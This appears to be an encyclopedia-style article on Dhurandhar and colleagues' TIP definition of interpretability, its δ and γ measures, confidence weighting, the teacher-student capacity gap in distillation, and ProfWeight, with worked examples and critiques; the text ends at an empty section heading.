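# Amit Dhurandhar's TIP framework: defining interpretability relative to a target model

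## The definition proposed in 2017 and how it changed by 2018

TIP, short for "typifying the interpretability of procedures", is a proposal for defining and measuring interpretability in machine learning. Amit Dhurandhar, Vijay Iyengar, Ronny Luss and Karthikeyan Shanmugam of IBM Research set it out in *TIP* (2017), which they posted in June and revised that December and again in October 2018. *TIP* defines the interpretability of a procedure relative to a target model, which may be a person or a piece of software. A procedure is any method that conveys information to the target model, for example by selecting useful input variables or by indicating which training examples deserve the most weight. The more this information reduces the target model's error, the more interpretable the procedure is relative to that target. This differs from common usage, in which an interpretable model is usually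 one that a person can understand.

### Background

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign labels such as "malware" or "ordinary code". Its error is the share of examples it labels wrongly. Researchers care about the error on new examples, so they assume that examples come from a distribution, a source that yields some kinds more often than others, and define expected error as the average over everything that source might yield. In practice they estimate it on a test set kept out of training. When the output is a number, such as a patient's medical costs next year, the error is an average distance between the predicted and true values.

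A learner chooses one model from a hypothesis class, the set of models available to it. One such class is all linear models on a fixed list of features (input variables). A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so a reader can see which features matter and by how much, at least when the list is short. Deep neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, come from far richer classes. They are often more accurate, but nobody can read them this way. In TIP, such a model is called the complex model when a procedure draws information from it.

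By 2017 researchers were publishing many methods for making models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found the term underspecified. Some researchers wanted trust, others causal insight or fairness, and few said which. He distinguished transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which give people useful information about a trained model without showing how it works. He also doubted that linear models are inherently interpretable, since nobody can hold thousands of weights in mind at once. He concluded that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a specific definition. Dhurandhar and his IBM colleagues took this as a call for a formalism, which goes somewhat further than what Lipton wrote.

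In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They sorted ways of evaluating it by how close they are to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the actual task; doctors, for example, make diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do simpler tasks. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal stand-in, such as the number of features in a model, so Doshi-Velez and Kim want the stand-in to be one that earlier experiments with people have validated.

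### The definition

Write M for the target model before it receives anything from the procedure and M′ for the target model afterwards. Both belong to a hypothesis class H, and e stands for expected error on a chosen target distribution. The procedure is δ-interpretable relative to M and that distribution if M′ is still in H and

e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M).

A δ near 0 means that the procedure removed almost all of the target's error. A δ of 1 guarantees only that the error did not increase, and if the smallest possible δ is above 1, the procedure increased the error. In an experiment with data on smells, for example, the error of lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many of its weights to exactly zero, fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Dividing 0.26 by 0.32 gives about 0.81, so the procedure removed roughly a fifth of the error and is 0.81-interpretable relative to lasso on those data. The formula compares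 the target's error before and after the procedure and does not include the complex model's accuracy.

A narrower version of the definition covers the case most people have in mind, where someone wants to learn something from an existing complex model. The procedure must derive its information from that model, whether by observing its inputs and outputs or by examining its internals, and the same inequality must hold for the target model.

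The condition that M′ stay in H limits what information can help. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), a short paper for a workshop in Sydney that August, illustrates this with the prediction of health-care costs. The target is a linear model that groups a patient's diagnoses into 32 broad categories, while the complex model uses 264 finer clusters. A procedure can identify which features the linear model should consider or how its weights should change. If it instead reports that two diagnoses together cost far more than the sum of their separate costs, the linear model has no term for that interaction, so the report does not count as an interpretation for this target, even if it is true.

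The same example also fits the condition poorly, because the procedure improves the linear model by adding 19 variables to it. The result is still linear, but linear models with more features can fit more patterns. The 2018 text of *TIP* concedes that adding variables breaks the "same class" requirement if classes are compared by VC dimension. This standard measure of a class's richness is the largest number of points to which its members can give every possible combination of labels. For linear classifiers, each added feature raises it by one. So "same class" has to mean something looser, roughly "same type of model", and the definition leaves the user to decide how loose.

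Other parts of the definition are flexible. The target distribution may be the one that produced the data, or a version reweighted to concentrate on one region, so the same formula covers explanations of single predictions and of whole models. The loss may be any measure of performance. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the usual scores of cluster quality for clustering, which has no labels, and expected reward for an agent that learns by trial and error.

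They also explain what they mean by information. In a two-class problem, a training label carries one bit of information about an example, which is the class it more likely belongs to. The probability of that class could still be anywhere from one half to one. A confidence score, the probability that a classifier gives to a label for one example, narrows this range. A complex model that passes on its confidence scores therefore gives a simple learner information that the labels alone do not contain. Much of the authors' later work grew out of this observation.

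### Why measure interpretability by performance

Dhurandhar and his coauthors borrow their first argument from the theory of computation, which classifies formal languages (sets of strings) by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise a regular language. The strings that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's form a context-free language, and recognising them takes a machine that can count without limit. A language's complexity is therefore defined relative to a class of machines. They propose that interpretability should likewise be defined relative to whoever or whatever receives the interpretation.

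This is a persuasive case for defining interpretability relative to a target model, and it fits ordinary experience, since an explanation that helps a cardiologist may be useless to a patient. The parallel with the theory of computation is looser for the measurement, δ. In that theory, a stronger machine recognises everything that a weaker one does. But the same information can give a stronger target model a worse δ than a weak one, because the stronger model often starts with less error and has less to gain. A good δ for linear models does not predict the δ for decision trees.

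In the 2018 text the authors add an argument about observers. Suppose a teacher explains something to a student, and a parent wants to know whether the student has understood. The parent cannot see understanding. What the parent can see is whether the student performs differently afterwards. Put the complex model in the teacher's place and the target model in the student's, and changed performance becomes the only evidence available to anyone outside. (Lipton has a similar scene, with a PhD student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper. The bare name of a conference is of little use to the student, who cannot combine it with what she already knows.)

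An observer can judge understanding only from behaviour, but that behaviour need not be accuracy on the original task. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe other tests that are also observable. People can be shown an explanation and an input and asked to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, or asked what would have to change for the model to answer differently. Similarly, the parent could ask the student what the teacher would say about a new problem. A student who predicts this correctly has understood the teacher but may get lower marks if the teacher is wrong, so TIP's measure cannot capture this kind of understanding.

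The workshop paper has a plainer and possibly better argument. People who ask for an interpretation want it to be relevant to their task. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that without a test of relevance, any observation would count as an explanation of anything else. Their test is whether the target model improves. On this reading, δ measures one property that a good interpretation should have, which is a more modest claim than that it measures interpretability itself.

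### From the workshop paper to the 2018 text

The two texts share the inequality but differ on several related points. In the workshop paper, the target "does not have to be interpretable", since it serves only as a benchmark for the relevance of the information. It could be a person, a decision tree or an entity with superhuman abilities. The paper presents this breadth as an advance over Doshi-Velez and Kim, for whom the final recipient is always a human. It also presents the breadth as practical, because the definition can be tested on simple models without first establishing what a human can understand.

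By October 2018, Dhurandhar and his coauthors had moved closer to the position they had earlier distinguished from their own. The target model now comes from a simpler class than the complex model, and they note that people can often read such models directly. This connects improving a piece of software to interpretation, because the improved software is itself legible. It also brings TIP very near to an example that Doshi-Velez and Kim list under functionally-grounded evaluation, better prediction by a model "already proven to be interpretable". Their example requires that someone has already run the experiments with people. In place of those experiments, the 2018 argument relies on the claim that such models are often readable, and Lipton's point about linear models with too many weights applies to that claim.

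Another change went in the opposite direction. In the workshop definition, the procedure communicates information to the target model, and M′ is the model that results from that information. The general definition of 2018 drops the communication and requires only an improved model in the same class, which makes it simpler and much broader.

The two versions also apply the term "δ-interpretable" to different things. In the workshop version of the narrower definition, a complex *model* is δ-interpretable if some procedure draws useful information from it. Nobody could show that a network lacks this property, because someone might later find a better procedure. The 2018 version applies the term to the procedure, which one can run and score. The authors also dropped a remark that a procedure which is δ-interpretable for one value of δ is so for every larger value. They had compared the resulting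 "partial ordering" to the complexity classes of computer science. For one target and one distribution, the order is in fact total, since each procedure has a smallest δ and any two of these values can be compared.

The framework never quite settled how to handle a person as the target, since people don't come with a hypothesis class. In the workshop paper, Dhurandhar and his coauthors suggest a few substitutes for future work. One is the set of models that use no more than seven pieces of information, based on the familiar estimate of short-term memory. Another is the set of models built from short logical formulas, based on the psychologist Jacob Feldman's finding that a concept feels harder the longer its shortest formula is. They add that an expert can probably take in more detail than a novice, so even a good substitute would need adjusting to the person.

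### Robustness

A doctor who recommends a treatment should be confident that it will work for this patient and for patients who differ a little from those in the trial. With this in mind the authors add a second number, γ, and a second set of test data that somebody has altered, by small perturbations for instance. For each model they take the error on the altered data minus the error on the ordinary data, and require that

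e_altered(M′) − e_ordinary(M′) ≤ γ · [e_altered(M) − e_ordinary(M)].

The left side is the gap after the procedure, and the bracket on the right is the gap before it. If γ is below 1, the gap has shrunk. All the errors are now estimates from samples, since in practice the distribution is unknown.

A short proposition connects this to the original definition. If the altered data also come from the target distribution and true errors replace estimates, both gaps are zero, the robustness condition becomes 0 ≤ 0, and only the condition on δ remains. The authors conclude that robustness is a concern only because test sets are incomplete, and that a model with low error over the whole domain would already be robust. This holds if altered examples are weighted by their probability, and the authors do say that a proper adversarial example should be a probable one. But an attacker can choose improbable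 inputs, and a model with a tiny average error can still fail on all of them.

The proposition also explains why several procedures have a published γ of 0. According to the 2018 text, this score means that nobody tested their robustness, not that they are perfectly robust. With no alteration, both gaps are zero, so any γ satisfies the inequality, and 0 is the smallest.

*TIP* illustrates both numbers with a simulated example in which the procedure raises the target model's accuracy from 0.766 to 0.782 on ordinary data and from 0.71 to 0.722 on data with flipped labels.

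| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, ordinary data | 0.234 | 0.218 | δ ≈ 0.932 |
| Error, flipped labels | 0.290 | 0.278 | |
| Gap | 0.056 | 0.060 | γ ≈ 1.071 |

The target improves on both sets of data, but γ is still above 1 because accuracy rose slightly more on the ordinary data than on the altered data. This is mostly a by-product of the gain in accuracy, and is weak evidence that the procedure reduced robustness. Random label flips would put γ above 1 after almost any improvement. If a share ρ of the test labels in a two-class problem flips at random, the accuracy of a model falls from a by ρ(2a − 1), so the more accurate model always loses more. For accuracies of 0.766 and 0.782, the ratio of the losses is 1.06 whatever the value of ρ, which is close to the 1.071 in the example.

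If the altered data happen to be easier than the ordinary data, the gap before the procedure is negative, and a smaller γ makes the condition easier to meet instead of harder. Anyone using γ therefore has to check the sign of that gap first.

### What the definition lets in

Almost every procedure is δ-interpretable if the term is treated as a yes-or-no property. As long as the target model made some errors to begin with, any procedure that keeps it in its class qualifies for a large enough δ, even one that ruins the model. Dhurandhar and his coauthors accept this and describe a procedure with δ above 1 as interpretable but bad. The meaningful information is therefore the value of δ rather than the label.

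δ can rank procedures tested with the same target model, dataset and measure of error. A procedure with a δ of 0.81 has helped more than one with 0.93, whatever cutoff anyone would choose. Comparisons across studies are less reliable because δ depends on how good the target model was at the start. Suppose a careless researcher had trained the lasso model in the smell experiment to an error of 0.40 instead of 0.32, and the procedure had still reduced it to 0.26. The δ would be 0.65 instead of 0.81, a much better score even though the final error was the same.

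The answer also doesn't help with procedures that achieve a good δ without interpreting anything. Collecting more training data or tuning the learning algorithm's settings may well reduce a linear model's error from 0.32 to 0.26 while the model stays linear. Under the general definition of 2018, such a procedure has a δ of 0.81. The workshop paper's requirement that information be communicated would not exclude it either, since extra examples provide information about the task and a better setting provides a little. Dhurandhar and his coauthors acknowledge this breadth in the workshop paper, where they allow for a procedure that acts as "an oracle conjuring up useful information", with no complex model behind it. Still, counting a larger dataset as an interpretation departs somewhat from the word's original purpose.

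The narrower version excludes most of these cases because the information has to come from a complex model. But it does not require faithfulness, meaning that the information accurately describes how the complex model works. The workshop paper opens with a neural network that detected malware very well but turned out to rely mainly on the comments in the code, which malware authors write badly or leave out. A procedure could use only this network's confidence scores to train a simple classifier on other features, such as which files a program opens. The simple classifier might improve a good deal, giving the procedure a low δ. But none of its weights would refer to the comments, so a security engineer who read them as an explanation of the network would misunderstand how it works.

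Lipton raises a problem with using error as the measure. People ask for interpretability, he argues, when predictive scores do not capture everything they care about. He cites a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. A procedure that passed the asthma pattern on to a simple model would lower that model's test error and so score well. If a doctor then noticed the asthma weight and removed it, the test error would rise again. Dhurandhar and his coauthors could reply that the user chooses the target distribution and should match it to the setting in which the hospital will use the model. That is right in principle, but data from that setting do not exist until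 someone has deployed the model.

When a person wants an explanation but does not intend to act on it, Dhurandhar and colleagues propose measuring the person's satisfaction, or their confidence in the complex model. This keeps the formula applicable but makes the faithfulness problem worse. Lipton had warned that explanations tuned to please their audience can be plausible and misleading, and an explanation that wins people's confidence in a bad model gets a low δ on this measure.

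## Scoring existing methods and teaching simple models, 2017 to 2018

After defining δ, Dhurandhar and colleagues calculated it for existing methods, using other researchers' published results and small experiments of their own. The 2018 text of *TIP* gives most of the underlying numbers, so anyone can redo the divisions.

### The table of scores

| Procedure | Target | What counts as error | Before | After | δ |
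|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 19 diagnosis variables | Linear model of health costs | Average error as a share of mean cost | 103.64% | 95.83% | 0.925 |
| LIME | Sparse linear classifier of book reviews | Important words missed | 82.6% | 7.9% | 0.10 |
| List of at most four rules | Engineer in a chip factory | Wafers outside specification | 20% | 19% | 0.95 |
| Decision sets | Students | Wrong answers | 50% (assumed) | 3% | 0.06 |
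| Decision lists | Students | Wrong answers | 50% (assumed) | 18% | 0.36 |
| MMD-critic | Nearest-prototype classifier | Digits misclassified | 25.9% | 23.7% | 0.92 |

The errors in these rows have little in common, so they don't show that decision sets are many times more interpretable than the health-cost procedure. The engineer read the rules, found a problem with some gas flows and fixed it, and the yield rose from 80% to 81%. Because δ depends on the starting point, the same one-point rise from 98% to 99% would have scored 0.5 instead of 0.95.

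The health-cost figures come from Chang and Weiner's *An in-depth assessment of a diagnosis-based risk adjustment model* (2010), which used the 2002 diagnoses of about 165,000 people in Taiwan to predict their costs in 2003. With the 19 added variables, the linear model had a slightly lower average error than the complex model with all 264, whose error was 96.52%. If error is instead measured as the share of variance left unexplained, δ is 0.87 and the complex model is slightly more accurate. For costs in the same year as the diagnoses, adding 33 variables reduced the average error from 94.42% to 77.93%, which makes δ 0.83.

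*TIP* responds to the objection that the added variables take the target out of its class by stating that experts still find the enlarged model readable. That may well be true, but human judgement then decides what counts as the same class, which the workshop paper aimed to avoid.

The book-review row has a more serious problem. LIME explains a single prediction of any classifier. It makes many copies of a review with words deleted at random, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a small linear model to those outputs. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. To test LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained classifiers that could use at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each classifier relied on. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. *TIP* mistakenly describes them as words that human experts had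 indicated. The δ of 0.1 therefore measures LIME's faithfulness to the classifier, not anyone's accuracy at labeling reviews.

Forty-seven students read rules for diagnosing diseases and then answered true-or-false questions, such as whether certain symptoms were enough to conclude that a patient had lung cancer. Some saw a decision set, in which each if-then rule stands alone. Others saw a decision list, in which a rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. Nobody tested the students beforehand, so *TIP* assumes they would have guessed and got half the answers right. But an answer counted as correct if it followed from the rules, whether or not it was true of actual patients, and the rules were poor predictors. The decision set scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A student could therefore answer every question correctly, giving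 a δ of 0, and be hardly better at diagnosis.

The lowest values in the table come from tests of whether an explanation, or its reader, recovers what a model does. The argument for δ leaves out this kind of understanding, which counts here only because the user may choose any measure of error. Where error means failure at the task itself, the scores above are between 0.92 and 0.95. The best task score elsewhere in the table is 0.58, for a policy that recommends holidays on a travel company's website, tested on simulated customers.

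Ribeiro and colleagues ran another experiment that suits the definition better, although *TIP* does not score it. They had two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first was right on 94.0% of its test set but only 57.3% of a separate collection of websites, because it relied on accidental clues such as message headers. The second, trained on cleaned data, was right on 88.6% and 69.0%. Most of the lay people who saw explanations of both picked the second as better for real use. Suppose a person would have chosen by test accuracy but changes their mind after reading the explanations. The error of their chosen classifier falls from 42.7% to 31.0% on the websites, for a δ of 0.73, but rises from 6.0% to 11.4% on the test set, for a δ of 1.9. The explanations therefore count as helpful or harmful depending on the target distribution, and someone who had only the test set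 would have scored them as harmful.

Dhurandhar and colleagues changed the δ for MMD-critic from 0.24 in the 2017 text to 0.92 in the 2018 text. This algorithm picks typical examples, called prototypes, from a dataset, and the target labels a new image by its nearest prototype. The data were from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the baseline was 200 randomly chosen prototypes. Neither text explains the change, but the error after the procedure was 0.237, which rounds to 0.24, so in 2017 the authors had probably entered the error itself instead of its ratio to the baseline error. A δ of 0.24 would mean that MMD-critic removed three quarters of the errors, but it removed about a twelfth. The 2018 table still has a discrepancy for k-medoids, an older way of picking typical examples. Its accuracy of 79.2% gives a δ of 0.80, but the table has 0.73.

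The robustness scores add little. Most rows have a γ of 0, which marks an untested procedure. MMD-critic's score of 0.98 comes from ten altered test sets, each limited to a single digit. Averaging over the ten sets would nearly restore the ordinary mix of digits, so if the score was computed that way, both gaps were close to zero and their ratio was mostly noise.

### Confidence weighting

*TIP* also proposes confidence weighting, a procedure that uses a trained complex model to weight the training examples for a simple target model. It requires labeled examples, preferably ones not used to train the complex model, since that model's predictions on its own training data tend to be nearly certain. The procedure records the probability that the complex model gives to each example's true label. The target model then trains on these examples as usual, except that its loss on each one is multiplied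 by the recorded probability.

Suppose the training data contain three handwritten sevens. The complex model gives the label "seven" a probability of 0.98 for a neat one, 0.80 for a slanted one, and 0.10 for one that looks like a 1. In ordinary training, each image gets a third of the total weight. With confidence weighting, the shares are 52%, 43% and 5%, so the last image has little effect on the target model. A simple model has little flexibility, and fitting a few strange sevens may make it misclassify several ordinary sevens.

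Boosting does the opposite and raises the weight of examples that earlier models got wrong. This works because boosting combines many models, whereas here the target has to remain a single simple model. Confidence weighting also works with almost any learner that accepts weighted examples, including decision trees, but it depends on how reliable the complex model's confidence is. If people in some region write their sevens like ones, and the complex model has not learned this, the target will not learn it either.

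### The error bound

*TIP* motivates the weighting with a bound on the target model's error (Theorem 2). The theorem covers problems with two classes, + and −, and assumes that the complex model's probabilities are the true ones. For instance, if the complex model gives an example a 70% chance of being +, then 70% of such examples are +.

Write p for the complex model's probabilities and q for the target's. The proof splits the target's error into two parts:

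error if p is true = (error if p is true − error if q is true) + error if q is true.

The difference in brackets cannot be larger than the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance in terms of a training loss. The remaining part is the error the target would make if its own probabilities were correct. This is small when the target has a wide margin, meaning that it strongly prefers one class. Squaring and combining the two parts gives

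error² ≤ average of [−p(+) log q(+) − p(−) log q(−)] + average of 2·exp(−2·|log q(+) − log q(−)|).

The first average is a training loss weighted by the complex model's confidence in each label. The second is the margin term, which shrinks as the target model's predictions become more confident.

The bound is loose. Suppose the complex model gives every example a 90% chance of one class and the target matches it perfectly. The target's true error is then 10%, but the right-hand side comes to about 0.35, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is below 59%, which is worse than guessing.

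The method also differs from the theorem in that it keeps only the true label's part of the weighted loss and drops the margin term, which is hard to add to an arbitrary training algorithm. The weighted loss in the bound includes both labels, and minimising it alone amounts to plain knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. If the only choices were one and seven, distillation would train the target model to give the third image a 90% probability of being a one, while confidence weighting would give the image little weight in training. The inequality no longer holds without the missing terms, so the theorem motivates the method but does not show that it works.

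A variant of the procedure trains the target on the complex model's predicted labels and weights each example by how far the complex model's confidence is from one half, so an example on which it is undecided gets zero weight. This variant has a tighter justification because its theorem is an exact equation. The target's error equals the error that no classifier could avoid, plus a penalty for each disagreement with the complex model, and the penalty grows with the complex model's confidence.

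### Experiments on smells, credit and digits

*TIP* tests both versions on data about smells. The dataset describes several hundred molecules by thousands of chemical features and records how pleasant nearly 50 people found each one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models predicted whether a molecule's average rating fell above or below 50. Confidence weighting reduced lasso's error from 0.32 to 0.26, and the variant reduced it to 0.27. The complex model, a random forest, had an error of 0.24, so both versions closed most of the gap. *TIP* ranks confidence weighting above the variant based on these scores (δ of 0.81 against 0.84), but with so few molecules the difference is only a handful of predictions.

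The authors then showed experts the most influential features in the improved lasso model. The experts recognised them as descriptions of a molecule's shape and of how charge moves across it. This is the paper's clearest example of people being able to interpret an improved simple model. The evidence would be stronger if the authors had also reported what the experts made of lasso's features before the weighting.

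The gains were small on credit data from the company FICO. A decision tree's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 71.6%, and the accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, rose from 66.9% to 67.8%. A complex model's accuracy was 73.4%.

The experiment on MNIST tested whether a better complex model is also a better teacher. The target was a single-layer network with about 8,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). The five teachers had roughly 25,000, 50,000, 400,000, 670,000 and 1.2 million parameters, and their accuracy increased with size. The teachers trained on a random half of the training images and scored the other half. The target then trained on that second half with the resulting weights. Error was measured on 10,000 test images for each of ten random splits.

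Every teacher helped, but the one with 50,000 parameters helped most, with a δ of 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the largest and most accurate teacher. *TIP* attributes this to the largest network's confidence, which was near 1 on almost 98% of the images. If the three sevens had received 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, each would count for about a third of the total, just as in ordinary training. Smaller teachers' confidence varied more across images, which gave the target more information about which ones were hard. The smallest teacher had the most varied confidence but was also the least accurate, so the best teacher had to balance variation in confidence with accuracy.

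For confidence weighting, this explanation follows almost directly from the method, since nearly equal weights cannot change the training much. But the measured effect is small. If the target misclassified 8% of the test images, which is typical for such a simple model, the gap in its error rate between the best teacher and the largest would be about a quarter of a percentage point. The paper concludes more broadly that an exceptional teacher may fail to notice which parts of a subject a student will find difficult. It adds that a better way of extracting information from the largest network might change the result.

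### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Researchers working on distillation, who call the target model the student, soon found the same pattern. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) used teachers with 4, 6, 8 and 10 convolutional layers to train a small image classifier with two. As the teachers got larger, their own accuracy rose, but the student's rose and then fell. Mirzadeh and colleagues believed they were the first to study this size gap between teacher and student, although *TIP* had reported a similar result for weighting by October 2018.

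They name two disadvantages of a larger teacher. A small student may be unable to imitate it. The teacher's probabilities also become more extreme and so carry less information, which is the explanation *TIP* gives. They therefore added a "teacher assistant", a medium-sized network that learns from the large teacher and then teaches the student. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this raised the student's accuracy from 72.57% to 73.51%. But an assistant is easier to imitate and also gives less extreme probabilities, so the improvement doesn't show which disadvantage mattered.

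Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, tried to separate the two. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, their student had an error of 30.24% without a teacher. With three teachers of increasing size, its error was 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%. One possible explanation was that a very confident teacher's probabilities resemble plain labels. They tested this by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities used to train the student. Larger teachers still produced worse students, so Cho and Hariharan rejected this explanation and concluded that small networks lack the capacity to imitate large ones.

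Their evidence against the confidence explanation is better than their evidence for the capacity one. On CIFAR-10 test images, students disagreed more often with the largest teacher than with the smallest. But if a student could not fit a large teacher, the same pattern should also appear on the images it trained on. For one of their two students, it did not. That student disagreed with the smallest teacher on 1.70% of training images and with the largest on 1.69%. These figures count only different labels, so they could miss differences in the probabilities.

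Later work on image classifiers gives the confidence explanation some support. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, found that larger teachers may be overconfident and argued that this is why students fail to imitate them. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that without softening, a student of three combined networks did no better than a student of one, because such networks fit their training data almost perfectly and give sharply peaked outputs. Softening can recover some of the information in those outputs. Confidence weighting as *TIP* describes it does not include softening, so it is more vulnerable to sharply peaked outputs than distillation is.

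A teacher model's size seems to affect how well its students perform, separately from its accuracy, at least for images. In a small experiment in *Better Teacher Better Student* (2022), more accurate teachers of the same design generally produced better students, but among teachers of similar accuracy, larger ones generally produced worse students.

The confidence explanation fits language models less well. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) finds that the best teacher's size is proportional to the student's, at about two and a half times as large, compared with about six times in the MNIST experiment. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that too capable a teacher eventually harms the student. It finds that the teacher's size and training data matter only through how well the teacher predicts text, and that the effect on the student depends on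 which of the two is the stronger learner. Even an excellent language model remains unsure of the next word in most sentences, because many words would fit. Its probabilities do not all collapse towards 1, as the largest MNIST teacher's did, so a lack of information in them is unlikely to be the main cause of the harm.

The explanation cannot apply when the student learns from a teacher's written reasoning, because the student receives text and no confidence scores, yet the effect appears there too. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) finds that small models can do worse with long reasoning or with reasoning from large teachers. Small models specialised in mathematics usually had less trouble than general ones, which suggests that a student's existing knowledge matters as well as its size. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical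 Perspective* (2026) cautions that analyses of distillation from probabilities do not carry over directly to this setting. It accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual tests show how much it matters in practice.

*TIP*'s more general suggestion, that a teacher's usefulness depends on its complexity relative to the student's, has held up better than its account of confidence scores. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap in reasoning to teachers whose outputs follow patterns too complex for the student to approximate. They adapt the teacher to the student before teaching begins, and their students outperformed those trained with existing remedies on a range of reasoning tests. When they used standard distillation to adapt the teacher, its own ability to reason collapsed.

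## Later methods for improving simple models, 2018 to 2021

In July 2018, Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues at IBM introduced ProfWeight in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*. To address the teacher network's overconfidence, ProfWeight draws on the network's inner layers as well as its final output. They cite *TIP* for one condition, that the complexity of the simple model stays fixed, and leave out most of the rest. They call the target model the "simple model", use accuracy in place of δ, and don't define interpretability. They value decision trees and lasso because experts already use and trust them. They use *TIP*'s confidence weighting as a baseline, which they call ConfWeight.

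*TIP* and ProfWeight may have influenced each other. ProfWeight appeared a year after the first version of *TIP*, but the last revision of *TIP* came three months after ProfWeight, and its baseline results on CIFAR-10 and chip etching are identical to ProfWeight's.

### How ProfWeight works

A deep network turns its input into a new list of numbers at each layer, and only the last layer gives the answer. ProfWeight attaches probes to earlier layers as well. Each probe is a linear classifier trained to predict the label from one layer's numbers while the network stays frozen. For each training example, the probabilities that the probes assign to the true label, ordered from the lowest layer to the highest, form a confidence profile. These probabilities are high almost from the start for a neatly written 4, but for a badly written one they may rise only near the last layers or not at all.

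ProfWeight first trains the simple model as usual and measures its error. It then discards every probe that does not beat the simple model by a chosen margin, since a teacher should be at least as good as the student. In the simpler version, each example's weight is the remaining probes' average confidence on it. ProfWeight then retrains the simple model with these weights. If only the last probe remains, ProfWeight reduces to ConfWeight.

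In the example of the three sevens, the network's final confidence in the true label might be 0.98 for the neat seven, 0.97 for the slanted one and 0.99 for the one that looks like a 1. ConfWeight would then weight them almost equally. If two earlier probes give 0.82 and 0.90 for the neat seven, 0.43 and 0.70 for the slanted one, and 0.06 and 0.15 for the one that looks like a 1, averaging these with the final confidences gives 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. The images then get 45%, 35% and 20% of the total weight.

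The other version trains a small neural network to turn the confidence scores into weights. It alternates between fitting the simple model and adjusting the weights to lower that model's weighted loss. Minimizing this loss alone would push every weight to zero, so a penalty keeps the average weight near 1.

The theorem that Dhurandhar and his coauthors use to support the penalty is false. They define the ideal weight for an example as its true frequency divided by the frequency that the simple model implicitly assigns to it. According to the theorem, if weights of this general form average to 1, they must be the ideal ones. Suppose a class contains three kinds of example with true frequencies of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the simple model's implicit frequencies are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The ideal weights are 2, 2/3 and 2/3, which average to 1 under the simple model's frequencies. The weights 3/2,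 1 and 1/2, which belong to a model that treats all three kinds as equally common, also average to 1 under those frequencies, so the penalty does not identify the ideal weights, although it does stop the weights from collapsing.

### Chip etching and CIFAR-10

ProfWeight's best result comes from a semiconductor plant. Measuring how much metal has been etched from a wafer requires expensive instruments and slows production, so the plant's engineers wanted to predict whether the amount was too small, too large or within specification. They had 5,104 readings for each wafer, such as pressures, gas flows and the time since the last cleaning. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained models on the earliest 70% of the 100,023 wafers and tested them on the rest. A neural network reached 91.2% accuracy, but an engineer preferred a decision tree.

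| Method | Accuracy of the tree | Error | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 74.3% | 25.7% | |
| Distillation | 75.6% | 24.4% | 0.95 |
| ConfWeight | 77.1% | 22.9% | 0.89 |
| Tree extraction | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| ProfWeight, averaged weights | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0.49 |
| ProfWeight, learned weights | 87.4% | 12.6% | 0.49 |

*TIP* gives the δ values for distillation and ConfWeight, and the others can be calculated by dividing the published errors. Tree extraction builds a tree to imitate a complex model. ProfWeight halved the tree's errors and closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network. With about 30,000 test wafers, a gain this large is not plausibly due to chance.

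The authors attribute ConfWeight's weaker result to the same overconfidence that limited *TIP*'s largest MNIST teacher. The setup may also have contributed, because they describe a single training set for these data. The network may therefore have scored the wafers it was trained on, which *TIP* advises against. ConfWeight might have done better with scores on wafers the network had not been trained on.

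On CIFAR-10, the teacher was a 15-block network with 84.5% accuracy, and the students were smaller networks of the same type. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent.

| Method | 3 blocks | 5 blocks | 7 blocks | 9 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 73.15 | 75.78 | 78.76 | 79.90 |
| Distillation | 65.84 | 70.09 | 73.40 | 77.30 |
| ConfWeight | 76.27 | 78.54 | 81.46 | 82.09 |
| ProfWeight, averaged weights | 76.56 | 79.25 | 81.34 | 82.42 |
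| ProfWeight, learned weights | 77.52 | 78.24 | 80.16 | 81.65 |

Weighting clearly helps here, but the profiles add little. Averaged weights beat ConfWeight by at most 0.71 points and lose to it on the seven-block network. Learned weights beat it on the smallest network and lose on the other three. These figures don't support the paper's claim that ProfWeight consistently outperforms its competitors. The authors suggest that a teacher with only moderate accuracy already has varied confidence scores, so the earlier layers have less to add. The probes they kept also had similar accuracies, between 79.6% and 84.5%, so averaging them could not change the weights much.

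### The comparison with distillation

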